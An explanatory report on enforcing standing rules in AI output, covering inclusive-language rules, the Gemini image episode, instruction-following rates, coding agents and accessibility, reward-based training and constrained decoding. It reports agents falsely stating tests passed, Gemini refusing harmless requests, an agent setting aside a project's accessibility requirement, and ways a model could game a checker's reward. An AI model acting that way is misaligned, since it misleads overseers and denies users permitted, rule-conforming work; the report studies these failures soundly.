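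Public institutions disagree about inclusive language, sometimes even when they write in the same language. The city of Zurich's *Reglement über die sprachliche Gleichstellung* (2022) requires official texts to address people of all genders, including non-binary people, and to make them visible. The city permits the gender star, as in "Mitarbeiter\*innen" (employees), but not in legislation, according to the city government of Bern. Bluewin's *Municipal vote ZH Zurich voters stick to the gender star* (2024) reports that opponents, who called for understandable, legible language, proposed banning the star, and that the city's voters rejected the ban in November 2024. DW's *Germany's Bavaria cracks down on gender-sensitive language* (2024) describes a Bavarian regulation from March 2024 that bars state authorities from using asterisks and colons inside nouns, on the grounds that language must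 be clear and understandable.

Newer texts show the same split. A form that Seville's city council printed in March 2026 (Ayuntamiento de Sevilla, 2026) cites Spain's 2007 equality law, which calls for non-sexist language in public administration. Brazil's plain-language law of November 2025 (Diário Oficial da União, *Lei Nº 15.263, de 14 de novembro de 2025*, 2025) bars public bodies from using new gender inflections that depart from established grammar. The same article forbids pejorative terms and requires language accessible to people with disabilities, so its drafters evidently saw no conflict between these aims.

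Both sides justify their rules by the effect on readers. Stadt Wien, Vienna's city administration, argues in its guide that language and images shape how people think about each other, so wording that mentions only men leaves others out. The Bavarian and Brazilian rules put ease of understanding first. Writers can sometimes satisfy both sides with a noun such as "Mitarbeitende" (employees), a German plural that shows no gender and so needs no gender star, but not every noun has such a form.

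R, the set of outputs that meet the rule as meant, differs between institutions. Zurich's administration may use "Mitarbeiter\*innen" in a notice, but Bavaria's may not. Improving the model or the check cannot remove this difference, so a company writing for both authorities would need two rules and a reliable way to tell which applies.

### How well models write and rewrite inclusive text

Once a rule specifies which terms to avoid, researchers can measure how often a model uses them. In the 2025 study that Mass General Brigham describes, 14 language models answered 60 questions about addiction and alcohol-related liver disease, and physicians checked the answers against the guidelines of two US health institutes. Stigmatizing terms appeared in 35.4% of the answers without special instructions and still appeared in 6.3% with them. Longer answers broke the rule more often. The release reports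 an 88% lower likelihood, which matches the fall in the odds (the share of answers with such terms divided by the share without). The share itself fell by 82%.

*Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reviews evidence that models often use person-first wording for depression or anxiety but do so less reliably for addiction, and that they are especially likely to write "addict" when the user already has.

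Rewriting is harder in a language with grammatical gender. Wróblewska and Żuk had people rewrite Polish texts inclusively, trained several small open models on about 23,500 of the resulting examples and tested them on 5,278 more. They compared the words each model changed with those changed in the human version. Precision is the share of a model's changes that were right, and recall is the share of the necessary changes that it made. The results below are percentages for Bielik-11B, the best model.

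| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guidelines | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, English guidelines in the prompt | 1.73 | 15.34 | 3.11 |
| Trained, no guidelines | 72.68 | 65.09 | 68.68 |
| Trained, Polish guidelines in the prompt | 32.09 | 57.58 | 41.22 |

The untrained model's very low precision is partly due to the scoring, which counts every unrequested change of wording as an error. Recall, the share of necessary changes the model made, is more informative. It was about 15% for the untrained model with detailed guidelines, and training raised it to 65%. The trained model did worse when it was also given guidelines, possibly because it had already learned the behavior. The human annotators reached 87% to 90% agreement on which words to change. The models tested were small, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

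It's also hard to score such text automatically. In a separate test on 114 translations into Polish, Wróblewska and Żuk had another language model rate inclusivity from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated only moderately with a person's (0.52, where 1 is perfect). A competition with data in several languages, described in *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), also used a model as judge, with spot checks by experts. Its overall score averages three ratings: how well the rewrite removes assumptions about gender, how neutral its terms are, and how well it reads and keeps the meaning. A system rated 100, 40 and 100 would score 80 overall despite failing on neutral terms, so the separate rating for those terms is more useful to a developer with a standing rule.

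### Diversity instructions and the Gemini pictures

A sentence about "a flight attendant" needn't mention sex or skin color, but a picture has to show somebody. By default, an image model tends to repeat whatever was common in its training data, so companies began to intervene between the user's request and the picture. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 2 would produce a more diverse range of people when a request such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. One way to do this is to add words to the request before the image model receives it, without showing them to the user.

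In February 2024 such a rule failed publicly at Google. Its chatbot Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to generate images of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused the image tool within weeks of its launch (Morris, 2024).

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Many users at the time blamed hidden additions to their prompts. Raghavan mentions only tuning, so Google's account doesn't establish where in the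 system the rule was applied. Google restored pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users.

In *AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery*, Heley, Hom and Laestadius (2026) made 84 pictures with ChatGPT in June 2025. They made half of them with a version given five published guidelines on respectful images of addiction. Without the guidelines, 38% of the pictures were highly stigmatizing, with at least three faults such as visible drugs or a dark setting. Person-first wording in the request made no difference. With the guidelines, no picture was highly stigmatizing, and 98% had none of the faults.

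The guidelines also changed who appeared in the pictures. White men were the central figure in 81% of the pictures made without the guidelines, while Black women were the central figure in 74% of those made with them. This can happen when the model writes the image prompt. When the researchers asked the guided version to write a prompt for a respectful image of "a person with a substance use disorder", it specified a Black woman in her early thirties.

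Any one of these pictures could be acceptable, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong with who appears in them. A rule about the range of people shown applies to many outputs together. The travel company could enforce it for pictures of cabin crew by having a program draw each person's traits at random, in proportions the company has chosen. It would still have to recognize requests where the people shown should be historically accurate, such as one for the crew of a Viking ship.

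## Asking or training the model to follow a rule

The easiest way to enforce a standing rule is to tell the model about it. The travel company can add "use gender-neutral job titles" to its assistant's input in a minute, without any extra software. The model may not always follow a prompt-only rule like this. Training can make it follow the rule more often, but a trained model can still break it.

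### System prompts, project files and Skills

Developers can put a rule in the system prompt, which comes before every conversation. Coding agents are programs in which a language model writes files and runs commands in a loop. Developers who work with them usually put their rules in a project file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent loads whenever it works on that project. Rules can also go in a Skill, an instruction file that the agent loads only if the task seems to match the file's description. A Skill can include scripts for the agent to run.

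In each case the rule enters the model's input as extra tokens, which change the scores of the possible next tokens. Suppose the rule on job titles lowers the score of "stewardess" by 4.6. At a temperature of 1, this divides the word's odds by about 100. The odds stay above zero because exp(z) is positive for every finite score z, so the instruction doesn't rule out any output.

Wording can affect how much the scores change. GitHub's *copilot instructions*, a guide to writing project files for its coding assistant, recommends words such as MUST and SHOULD NOT because language models respond well to them. That may be true, but "MUST" is still only a token in the input and can't force the model to comply. Detail seems to help too. In *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, the accessibility specialist Gustafson had GPT-4 write form fields and menus, running each prompt ten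 times. When asked for a group of checkboxes with at least one selection required, the model often marked every box as required, so users couldn't submit the form without ticking them all. The code improved greatly when the prompt included examples of corrected errors, and Gustafson advises developers to give detailed instructions instead of just pointing to WCAG.

A rule in a separate file can also fail because the agent never opens the file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of rules files for coding agents, cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened a policy file in 12 of 347 runs. Some of them wrote that all tests had passed when they had not run a matching check.

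### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a system prompt contains 20 rules and the model follows each of them 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that an output obeys all 20 is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82,

so nearly one output in five breaks at least one rule. For all 20 to hold in 99% of outputs, the model would have to follow each one about 99.95% of the time.

Whether failures are independent has a limited effect on the share of clean outputs, which would be 99% if the failures always coincided and 80% if they never did. Independent failures give a result close to 80%.

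Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether real failures behave this way. Each prompt asked for a short text that obeyed between 1 and 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked every rule. Over 15 models, the average chance of following any one rule fell gently as the number of rules, k, grew:

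72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

The chance that a model followed every rule fell sharply as the number of rules grew. With eight rules, models followed each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, dropped below a 50% chance of following every rule at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Vasileva also found an average correlation of 0.067 between the failures of two rules, so the failures were nearly independent. Even so, the published averages can't simply be multiplied, because 41% to the power of eight is less than 0.1%, far below the measured 5.7%. The average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 42.1% of the rules and gave fully correct answers almost as often (39.4%), which suggests that its failures often occurred together.

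These rules were harder to follow than most standing rules. A model has to keep count to write exactly three paragraphs, and Vasileva found that compliance with rules of this kind fell most as more rules were added, while compliance with rules that need only a simple yes-or-no decision hardly fell. Avoiding "stewardess" is closer to a yes-or-no decision. Asking the models to plan their answer first made no difference, and letting them correct themselves or try five times helped them follow only one or two more rules.

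### Longer lists of rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as required words and word-count ranges. By 80 rules, no model produced a fully compliant answer, whether the rules were presented in a table, a list or prose. A model that followed each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, would follow them all in 45% of answers, so these models must have followed individual rules less than 99% of the time. Putting the rules in the system prompt instead of the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

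Models also failed to follow many instructions in other tests. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 benchmark of 20 models in which the best model included only 68% of 500 required words in a business report. Another benchmark used instructions from real agent applications, and the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. The measured success rate also depends on how the output is checked. In one experiment with ten instructions, the rate was 65.7% when a language model acted as judge but 21.3% when a program did the checking.

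The effect of adding rules to a prompt can depend on where they apply. *LIFT* (2026) tested documents in which each rule applied to a particular section. When the number of rules per section was held constant, adding rules elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on the best models, though smaller models kept getting worse. Developers can therefore benefit somewhat from applying rules only to the parts of an output that need them. This doesn't help with rules that apply everywhere, like the travel company's rule on job titles.

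### Conflicting rules and long sessions

In May 2026, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* reported tests of how well a coding agent followed an instruction in its project file. Neither lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines nor adding a contradicting instruction in a second file had a detectable effect on compliance. This is better than the results above would suggest, but the instruction was deliberately trivial. Compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session.

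Accuracy in following rules also declines over long conversations. Kutomanov describes a 2026 test in which models had to follow rules on style, language or format over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several. Replacing a rule partway through restored accuracy to its original level, but it then fell faster. In several other studies, repeating the rules at the end of the input recovered much of the loss, so part of the problem seems to be that instructions lose influence as more text follows them. The travel company could repeat its three rules before every answer at little cost.

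Following an instruction can also be a mistake. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, two widely used coding agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. If the travel company redesigns its pages but forgets to update the file, an agent may keep applying the old colors.

Following rules can also make a model worse at its task. In a study that Kutomanov reviews, requirements on the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. A developer who measures only whether the model follows the rules would miss this drop in accuracy.

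### Ninety websites from coding agents

*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents handle accessibility when nobody asks for it, and what changes when they get a Skill. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The agents built 90 websites for three projects: a course catalog, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The prompts described the features in detail and left the implementation to the agent.

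The researchers tested more than the home pages. A program clicked through each site, filled in its forms and saved the page at several points, and three automated checkers, including axe-core, examined the saved pages. Huq and colleagues combined the reports into a score:

score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB)/2)

VP, violation prevalence, is the share of interface elements with a detected violation. CB, criterion breadth, is the share of checker-covered WCAG criteria that the site violates at least once. A site scores 85 if a fifth of its elements fail and it violates a tenth of those criteria. The score is useful for comparing sites, but a site with 97 points still fails WCAG.

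None of the 90 sites was free of violations. The average score was 88.33, with a range from 73.87 to 97.24, and the average site had about 80 faulty elements. The most frequent violations were these:

| WCAG criterion | Typical fault | Sites affected, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | Pale secondary text | 90 |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | Form field or button without a name for screen readers | 58 |
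| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | Structure visible on screen but missing from the code | 37 |
| 2.5.3 Label in Name | Spoken name differs from the visible label | 36 |
| 3.1.1 Language of Page | Page doesn't declare its language | 29 |

Every site failed on color contrast, with about 63 elements affected on average. Huq and colleagues suggest that one bad color choice spreads through a whole site because the agent reuses it for dates, captions and buttons. If so, fixing one color could remove dozens of violations.

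Eighty of the sites passed every functional test, and the agents spent almost half of their actions on verification, but no agent checked specifically for accessibility in any of the 90 runs. The models did know about accessibility. Their reasoning summaries mentioned it in 39 of the 81 runs where the summaries were readable. The score differed significantly between models, averaging 92.85 for Sonnet 5 and 84.77 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not between agents or with a higher reasoning effort setting.

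Identical runs also gave different results. The researchers ran each of 12 combinations of project, agent and model three times, and the best and worst runs differed by 6.60 points on average. If a developer tries a new instruction once and the score rises by five points, the increase may be due to chance alone.

### What the Skills changed

To find realistic Skills, Huq and colleagues collected thousands from GitHub and chose two. One was a general Skill for auditing accessibility, and the other covered only contrast and included three scripts for checking it. They edited both descriptions so that agents would load the Skills on their own after building a site, then reran 24 of the original combinations with each.

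| Average over 24 matched sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with a contrast violation | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness, out of 100 | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 | 11 | 19 |

Both Skills raised the score significantly, but no site became free of violations. With the general Skill, 19 sites improved and five got worse. The average gain of 4.07 points is smaller than the typical spread between identical runs, so it is some evidence of the Skill's effect across many sites but little evidence of its effect on the next one. The specialized Skill was not significantly better than the general one, even on contrast.

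Only 11 of the 24 runs with the general Skill performed an accessibility check, although checking was the Skill's main purpose. The model had evidently received the instructions, since all 22 runs with readable reasoning mentioned accessibility. The contrast Skill supplied ready-to-run scripts, and 19 of its runs used some accessibility check. This suggests that an agent is more likely to follow an instruction that comes with the means to carry it out, but the two Skills also differed in other ways.

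The general Skill reduced functional correctness by 19 points on average and by more than 30 for the meal planner, from 93.06 to 62.50. Huq and colleagues do not establish why. Better labels are of little use to a blind person if the planner no longer saves recipes. Some repairs also created new barriers. Agents added longer screen-reader descriptions that no longer contained the words visible on the button, so people who control a computer by voice might say "Save" and get no response.

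Three blind testers tried six of the sites, one pair for each project, and reported the following numbers of accessibility problems without and with the general Skill:

| Project | Tester 1 | Tester 2 | Tester 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalog | 4 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Meal planner | 10 → 9 | 7 → 5 | 5 → 6 |
| Travel journal | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |

The total fell from 38 to 32, a much smaller improvement than one might expect from the fall in contrast violations. Blind testers can't report low contrast, which was the most common fault, and the study included nobody with low vision. The testers also didn't report more problems where the checkers counted more faults. Without the Skill, the checkers counted 25 faulty elements in the travel journal and 15 in the planner, but the testers reported only 7 problems on the journal and 22 on the planner.

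The sample covers only three kinds of website, all built with the same web framework, and the Skills were popular ones, not necessarily the best available. Results for particular models will also soon be out of date. But the score depends on automated checkers, which miss many barriers, so the 90 failures are stronger evidence than a clean result would have been.

### Earlier studies and a bug report

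Explicitly asking older models for accessibility had already given mixed results. In *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, Guriţă and Vatavu (2025) had GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku design the home page of a banking app. Experts who rated the pages on ten criteria found a violation rate of 58% with a plain prompt and 19% with a prompt that spelled out accessibility requirements. But the violation rate found by an automated tool, which covered 50 criteria, rose slightly, from 15.93% to 17.32%.

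The experts found more contrast and zoom violations with the accessibility prompt than without it, even though the prompt specified a contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 and a zoom level of 200%. With the prompt, each type of violation occurred on four of 20 pages, so chance could explain the increase. Still, specifying exact numbers evidently did not ensure that the model met them.

Many developers never ask the model to follow a rule. Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeA11y*, watched 16 developers edit real websites, partly with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. None mentioned accessibility in a prompt, including the two who knew the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The researchers then built an assistant, CodeA11y, with standing instructions to write code that conforms to WCAG. It also used a checker's error reports and reminded developers of unfinished steps.

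In a second study with 20 developers, form labels received an average rating of 1.5 with CodeA11y and 0.5 with Copilot, on a scale from 0 to 2. Contrast averaged 1.3 with CodeA11y and 0.7 with Copilot, and text alternatives averaged 0.7 and 0.1. The reminders eliminated empty text alternatives, but half of the CodeA11y users still wrote uninformative ones. Some also deleted accessibility features while adjusting the look of a page. A standing instruction can help when a developer forgets to ask for accessibility, but it can't supply information that only the developer has, such as why an image is on the page.

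A talk at Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, transcribed in Gustafson's *Content tagged AI/ML*, gives a similar ranking. Unaided coding models passed 8% to 25% of the accessibility checks that a program can perform. Instruction files raised this to between 37% and 60%, and Skills to roughly 86%. Only agents that ran tests and kept correcting their code passed every check. The talk doesn't explain how the speakers obtained these figures, so the order is more informative than the exact values.

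A bug report from the same year, Gustafson's *LLM biased against accessible code (Claude Code issue #56079)*, describes an agent that apparently set aside a rule it had been given. A user complained that Claude Code treated accessibility fixes as optional although the project's requirements file said "WCAG 2.2 AA minimum". When asked about this, the model answered that it weighed such fixes against other goals even when the project's own rules required them. Gustafson concludes that the agent made a conscious choice, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a model's explanation of its own behavior may not describe the actual cause. The report covers a single case, though it fits the finding that models can mention accessibility in their reasoning and then check nothing.

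### Training a model on a checker's score

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its scores, whereas a prompt has to work anew in every conversation. For example, in *A11yn*, Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name to write accessible web pages. They started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and 6,800 written requests for web pages, with no example answers to imitate. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rates the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely.

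For each request, the model generated six pages. The program opened them in a browser and ran axe-core, which sorts violations by severity. The reward for a page was

r = max(0, 2.0 − p), where p = 0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical

and each word stands for the number of affected elements. A page with three serious violations and one critical one has a penalty of 1.3 and earns 0.7. The program then compared each page with the other five:

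advantage = (reward − average reward of the six) / standard deviation of the six

Training raised the probability of tokens in pages with a positive advantage and lowered the probability of tokens in the other pages. Another term in the training objective penalized large departures from the model's original behavior.

The reward's floor at zero limits what the model can learn from very bad pages. A page with seven serious violations already gets a reward of zero, the same as a page with 70. If all six pages are that bad, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

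Yoon and colleagues tested the trained model on RealUIReq-300, a set of 300 requests they wrote by working backward from screenshots of real websites. Their main measure, the inaccessibility rate, is the sum of all violations, each weighted from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical), divided by the total number of page elements. It therefore measures the density of faults, not the share of inaccessible pages. Training cut the rate by about 60%, from 0.38 to 0.15. The untrained model reached 0.21 when it received the checker's findings and tried again. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, much larger models of the time, scored 0.27 and 0.29 without such feedback.

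More than half of the drop in faulty elements came from one rule, which requires all content to lie within marked regions such as the header or main section. A model can often satisfy this rule by wrapping the page in one extra tag. Violations of it fell from 894 to 143, while contrast violations fell only from 702 to 418, which is still more than one per page.

### Why a better score may not mean better access

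The same program, axe-core, supplied both the reward and the final measurement. The result therefore shows that the model learned to avoid what axe-core detects, but is much weaker evidence about barriers it doesn't detect.

Yoon and colleagues illustrate their method with a page that has a link reading "Click this link!" and an arrow image that links to the next page but has no text alternative. A11yn's version gives the arrow the text "Right arrow icon" and leaves the other link as it was. The checker reports no fault in either link, but a blind visitor still doesn't learn where the first one leads, and hears what the arrow looks like instead of what it does. "Next page" would have been a useful text alternative and would have earned the same reward.

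A model could find easier ways to score well, such as marking every image as decorative with an empty alt attribute, which axe-core accepts, or leaving out the images. By the formula alone, even a blank page without violations would earn the full 2.0 points. A11yn didn't produce blank pages. GPT-4.1 rated the appearance of its pages, including their relevance to the request, at 3.6 out of 5, the same as before training. The published figures imply that the pages had about a tenth fewer elements after training, far too small a reduction to explain the fall in violations. But the evaluation didn't test whether the text alternatives were useful, and it included no tests by people with disabilities.

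## Constrained decoding

Instructions and training change the scores of possible next tokens, but every token with a finite score keeps some probability. In constrained decoding, a program gives zero probability at each step to every token that would break a formal grammar. This can turn a prompt-only rule into a capability-bound one if a grammar can express the rule.

### From schema to mask

A grammar here is a finite set of rules that defines which strings of characters are valid. Developers seldom write one themselves. They usually describe the output they want in JSON Schema, a language for specifying data in the text format JSON, and software translates this schema into a grammar. A parser then follows the output as it grows and keeps track of what the grammar still permits. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general algorithm, which repeats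 these steps for every token:

1. The model computes a probability p(v) for each token v in its vocabulary, as it always does.
2. The program checks which tokens could come next without making a valid result impossible. These tokens form the allowed set M.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. The list of ones and zeros that does this is the mask.
4. The remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, so the program divides each of them by their sum, α. This is renormalization:

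 q(v) = p(v)/α if v is in M, and q(v) = 0 otherwise, where α = Σ p(v) over all v in M.

5. The program draws a token according to q, appends it and moves the parser forward.

The mask permits the token that ends the output only when the output is complete.

Step 2 is hard because tokens don't correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that one token may contain a whole symbol such as "true", part of one ("tru"), or several ("}]"). Running the parser from scratch on each of tens of thousands of candidates would take seconds per token, so engines do much of the work in advance. In *XGrammar*, Dong (2024) sorted the vocabulary into tokens the engine can check beforehand and tokens whose validity depends on the context, and reported speedups of up to 100 times over earlier engines.

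Agents are harder to constrain because the required format can change in the middle of an answer, when the model switches from prose to a tool call. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) switches to another grammar when certain tags appear in the output, and reuses parts of grammars that different requests share. It prepares grammars more than six times faster than earlier engines and adds almost nothing to the total response time, so speed is no longer much of an argument against masking.

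### A schema that "image" satisfies

Suppose the travel company wants every image on its results page to have a text alternative. It could use this schema for each image object:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "src": {"type": "string"},
    "alt": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\S.*$"}
  },
  "required": ["src", "alt"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern requires "alt" to start with a character other than a space, so the text can't be empty or blank. Generation then runs as follows:

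| Output so far | What the mask allows next | A token it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An opening brace | "Here" |
| `{"src":"plan.png",` | The name "alt" | The name "caption" |
| `{"src":"plan.png","alt":"` | Text that starts with a visible character | The closing quotation mark |
| `{"src":"plan.png","alt":"image` | More text, or the closing quotation mark | A raw line break |
| `{"src":"plan.png","alt":"image"` | The closing brace | A comma |

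Suppose that, in the third row, the model is most likely to leave the text empty. In this made-up example, it gives the closing quotation mark a probability of 0.70, a space 0.05, "image" 0.15 and "Cabin" 0.10. The mask blocks the first two, so α is 0.25, and renormalization raises the probability of "image" to 0.60 and that of "Cabin" to 0.40. The program probably draws "image", and the result satisfies the schema.

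The mask completely controls the braces and field names but leaves the wording of the text alternative almost free, so the output can satisfy the mask and still be useless to a traveler who cannot see the cabin plan. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures this freedom at each step as the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it ranges from 0 bits when only one token is allowed to 17 bits when all are, and nearly every step inside the text alternative is close to 17.

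The schema can make matters worse by forcing the model to describe a picture it never received. *Structured outputs*, OpenAI's developer guide to its version of this feature, warns that a model may invent content when the input doesn't fit the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values instead. The travel company's pattern forbids empty text, even for a decorative cloud, where it would be correct. The company could add a second kind of image object for decoration, with an empty "alt", but the model could then choose that kind for the cabin plan.

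### Soundness and completeness

Whether a mask works correctly depends on its soundness and completeness. Bhat and colleagues call a partial output viable if some continuation would make it valid. A mask is sound if, after any viable output, it allows only tokens that keep the output viable, and complete if it allows all such tokens.

A sound mask guarantees that every finished output follows the grammar. Generation starts from an empty output, which is viable as long as the grammar has any valid result. Each allowed token keeps the output viable, and the mask lets generation end only when the output is valid. Every finished output therefore lies in A, the set that the check accepts, so the program needn't test it afterwards. The "image" example shows that A may still include outputs outside R, the set of outputs that meet the rule as intended.

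An incomplete mask blocks some valid outputs. These errors are easy to miss because the model writes something else and no output is rejected.

According to Bhat and colleagues, Park and colleagues showed in 2025 that some optimized constrained decoding engines produced invalid outputs, some blocked valid tokens, and some never finished preparing simple grammars. The original XGrammar failed to compile one of their test grammars and crashed or looped on others. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes an approximate check that accepted a closing parenthesis after which no valid program was possible.

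Park and colleagues designed a simpler algorithm, GreatGramma, to avoid such mistakes, but its mask could allow the output to end in the middle of a symbol. Bhat and colleagues, who include two of GreatGramma's designers, found this bug while writing the algorithm in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They fixed it and proved the new version sound and complete, in what they believe is the first such proof for a complete checker.

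The proof assumes that each individual character also exists as a token and that the grammar has a separator, such as a line break, that always ends the preceding symbol and otherwise has no effect. Python and YAML may not meet the second condition because whitespace carries meaning in them. The proof also starts from a finished parser, so it doesn't cover mistakes in translating the developer's schema. Developers who use a different engine can't rely on the proof.

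### Where the providers' guarantees end

The main model providers all offer constrained decoding to a schema, usually under the name "structured outputs". OpenAI introduced the feature in August 2024. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta in November 2025, and the feature became generally available in February 2026. Google's *Structured outputs* describes the equivalent for Gemini models. Google guarantees adherence to the schema in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, and Anthropic promises "always valid" responses in *Structured outputs*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation also lists exceptions.

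The simplest failure comes from a length limit. If generation stops at the maximum number of tokens, the application may receive `{"src":"plan.png","alt":"Cabin plan with`. This text is viable, since a few more tokens would complete it, but it isn't valid JSON. *Lookahead-then-Verify* notes that its definition of a reliable constraint, like those in most earlier work, ignores the maximum length.

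A refusal can also replace the expected output. OpenAI returns it in a separate field so that the application can detect it. In Anthropic's service, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* notes that the response still has status code 200, which normally means success on the web. A program that checks only this code would treat the refusal as a normal answer. OpenAI's content filter can also stop generation partway.

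Other failures start with the schema, because providers support only part of JSON Schema. The obvious way to forbid an empty string is "minLength": 1, but OpenAI doesn't list "minLength" among its supported constraints and returns an error for unsupported schemas. It lists "pattern", which the travel company's schema uses, but not for fine-tuned models. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* says that Claude's structured outputs don't support string-length constraints either.

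Anthropic's software for Python and TypeScript can remove an unsupported constraint from the schema and add it to the field's description. The requirement that "alt" must not be empty is then only an instruction in the prompt during generation, although the developer's code looks the same. The Python software also validates the finished response, which may catch an empty text. The Java version rejects a schema with an unsupported constraint before sending it.

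Finally, a model can produce valid text without finishing. OpenAI warns that its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, may generate endless whitespace unless the model is told to write JSON. The blogger Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as explaining in 2024 that a confused model can get stuck printing valid output until it reaches the token limit, and that the customer pays for all of it. A sound mask doesn't prevent this, because a text alternative that reads "image image image" remains viable however long it gets. A pattern that limits the text to 200 characters would stop this loop, if the service accepts it.

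Based on the documentation, a response is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the schema only if the service enforced every part of it and generation ended normally, without a refusal. The application has to check how each generation ended.

### What masking does to probabilities

Renormalization multiplies the probability of every allowed token by the same factor, 1/α. A standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of this factor. The distortion at one step is therefore

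ln(1/α) = −ln α,

measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. If the model would have chosen a valid token anyway, α is 1 and the distortion is 0. If the valid tokens had a combined probability of only 0.02, it is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, and each valid token becomes 50 times as likely as before. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, add up these amounts over the whole output and call the average total a "projection tax".

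A low α is often harmless by itself. For example, a model that would usually begin with "The answer is" may give an opening brace very little probability, but the brace carries no meaning. But the model then has to continue from a beginning it would rarely have written, which can affect the rest of the output.

A second problem is that the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach it. Suppose the travel company allows two titles for crew members, "flight engineer" and "cabin crew", but forgot to include "flight attendant". For a picture of someone serving drinks, the model starts with "flight" with probability 0.6 and "cabin" with probability 0.4. After "flight", it gives "attendant" a probability of 0.99 and "engineer" 0.01. After "cabin", it gives "crew" a probability of 0.9.

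| Title | Probability without a mask | Share among allowed titles | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | 0.594 | Not allowed | 0 |
| Flight engineer | 0.006 | 1.6% | 60% |
| Cabin crew | 0.36 | 98.4% | 40% |

The mask has to allow "flight", because "flight engineer" is a permitted title. Once the program has drawn that word, only "engineer" can follow. Most of these pictures now get a title to which the model gave a very low probability. The distortion averages 2.8 nats, whereas choosing titles by their shares in the third column would satisfy the same rule with a distortion of 1.0 nats.

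Discarding invalid titles and trying again would produce exactly those shares, after 2.7 attempts on average in this example. For longer outputs, valid attempts may be too rare for this to work. Calculating the shares directly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes as generally impractical. Keeping several candidates and comparing them, as beam search does, helps avoid such traps but needs more computation for every output.

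### The dispute over formats and reasoning

In 2024, researchers began to argue about whether a required format makes models reason worse. Reddy and colleagues cite three works from 2024 and 2025 that found losses of 10% to 30% compared with unconstrained generation. The first is *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam and colleagues.

In other experiments, constraints did not reduce the share of outputs that did what the task required, and raised it by up to 7%. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested models that can fill in a text in any order, on tasks such as writing C++ code and extracting data as JSON. The constrained outputs were always valid, except when the search for a permitted token ran out of time.

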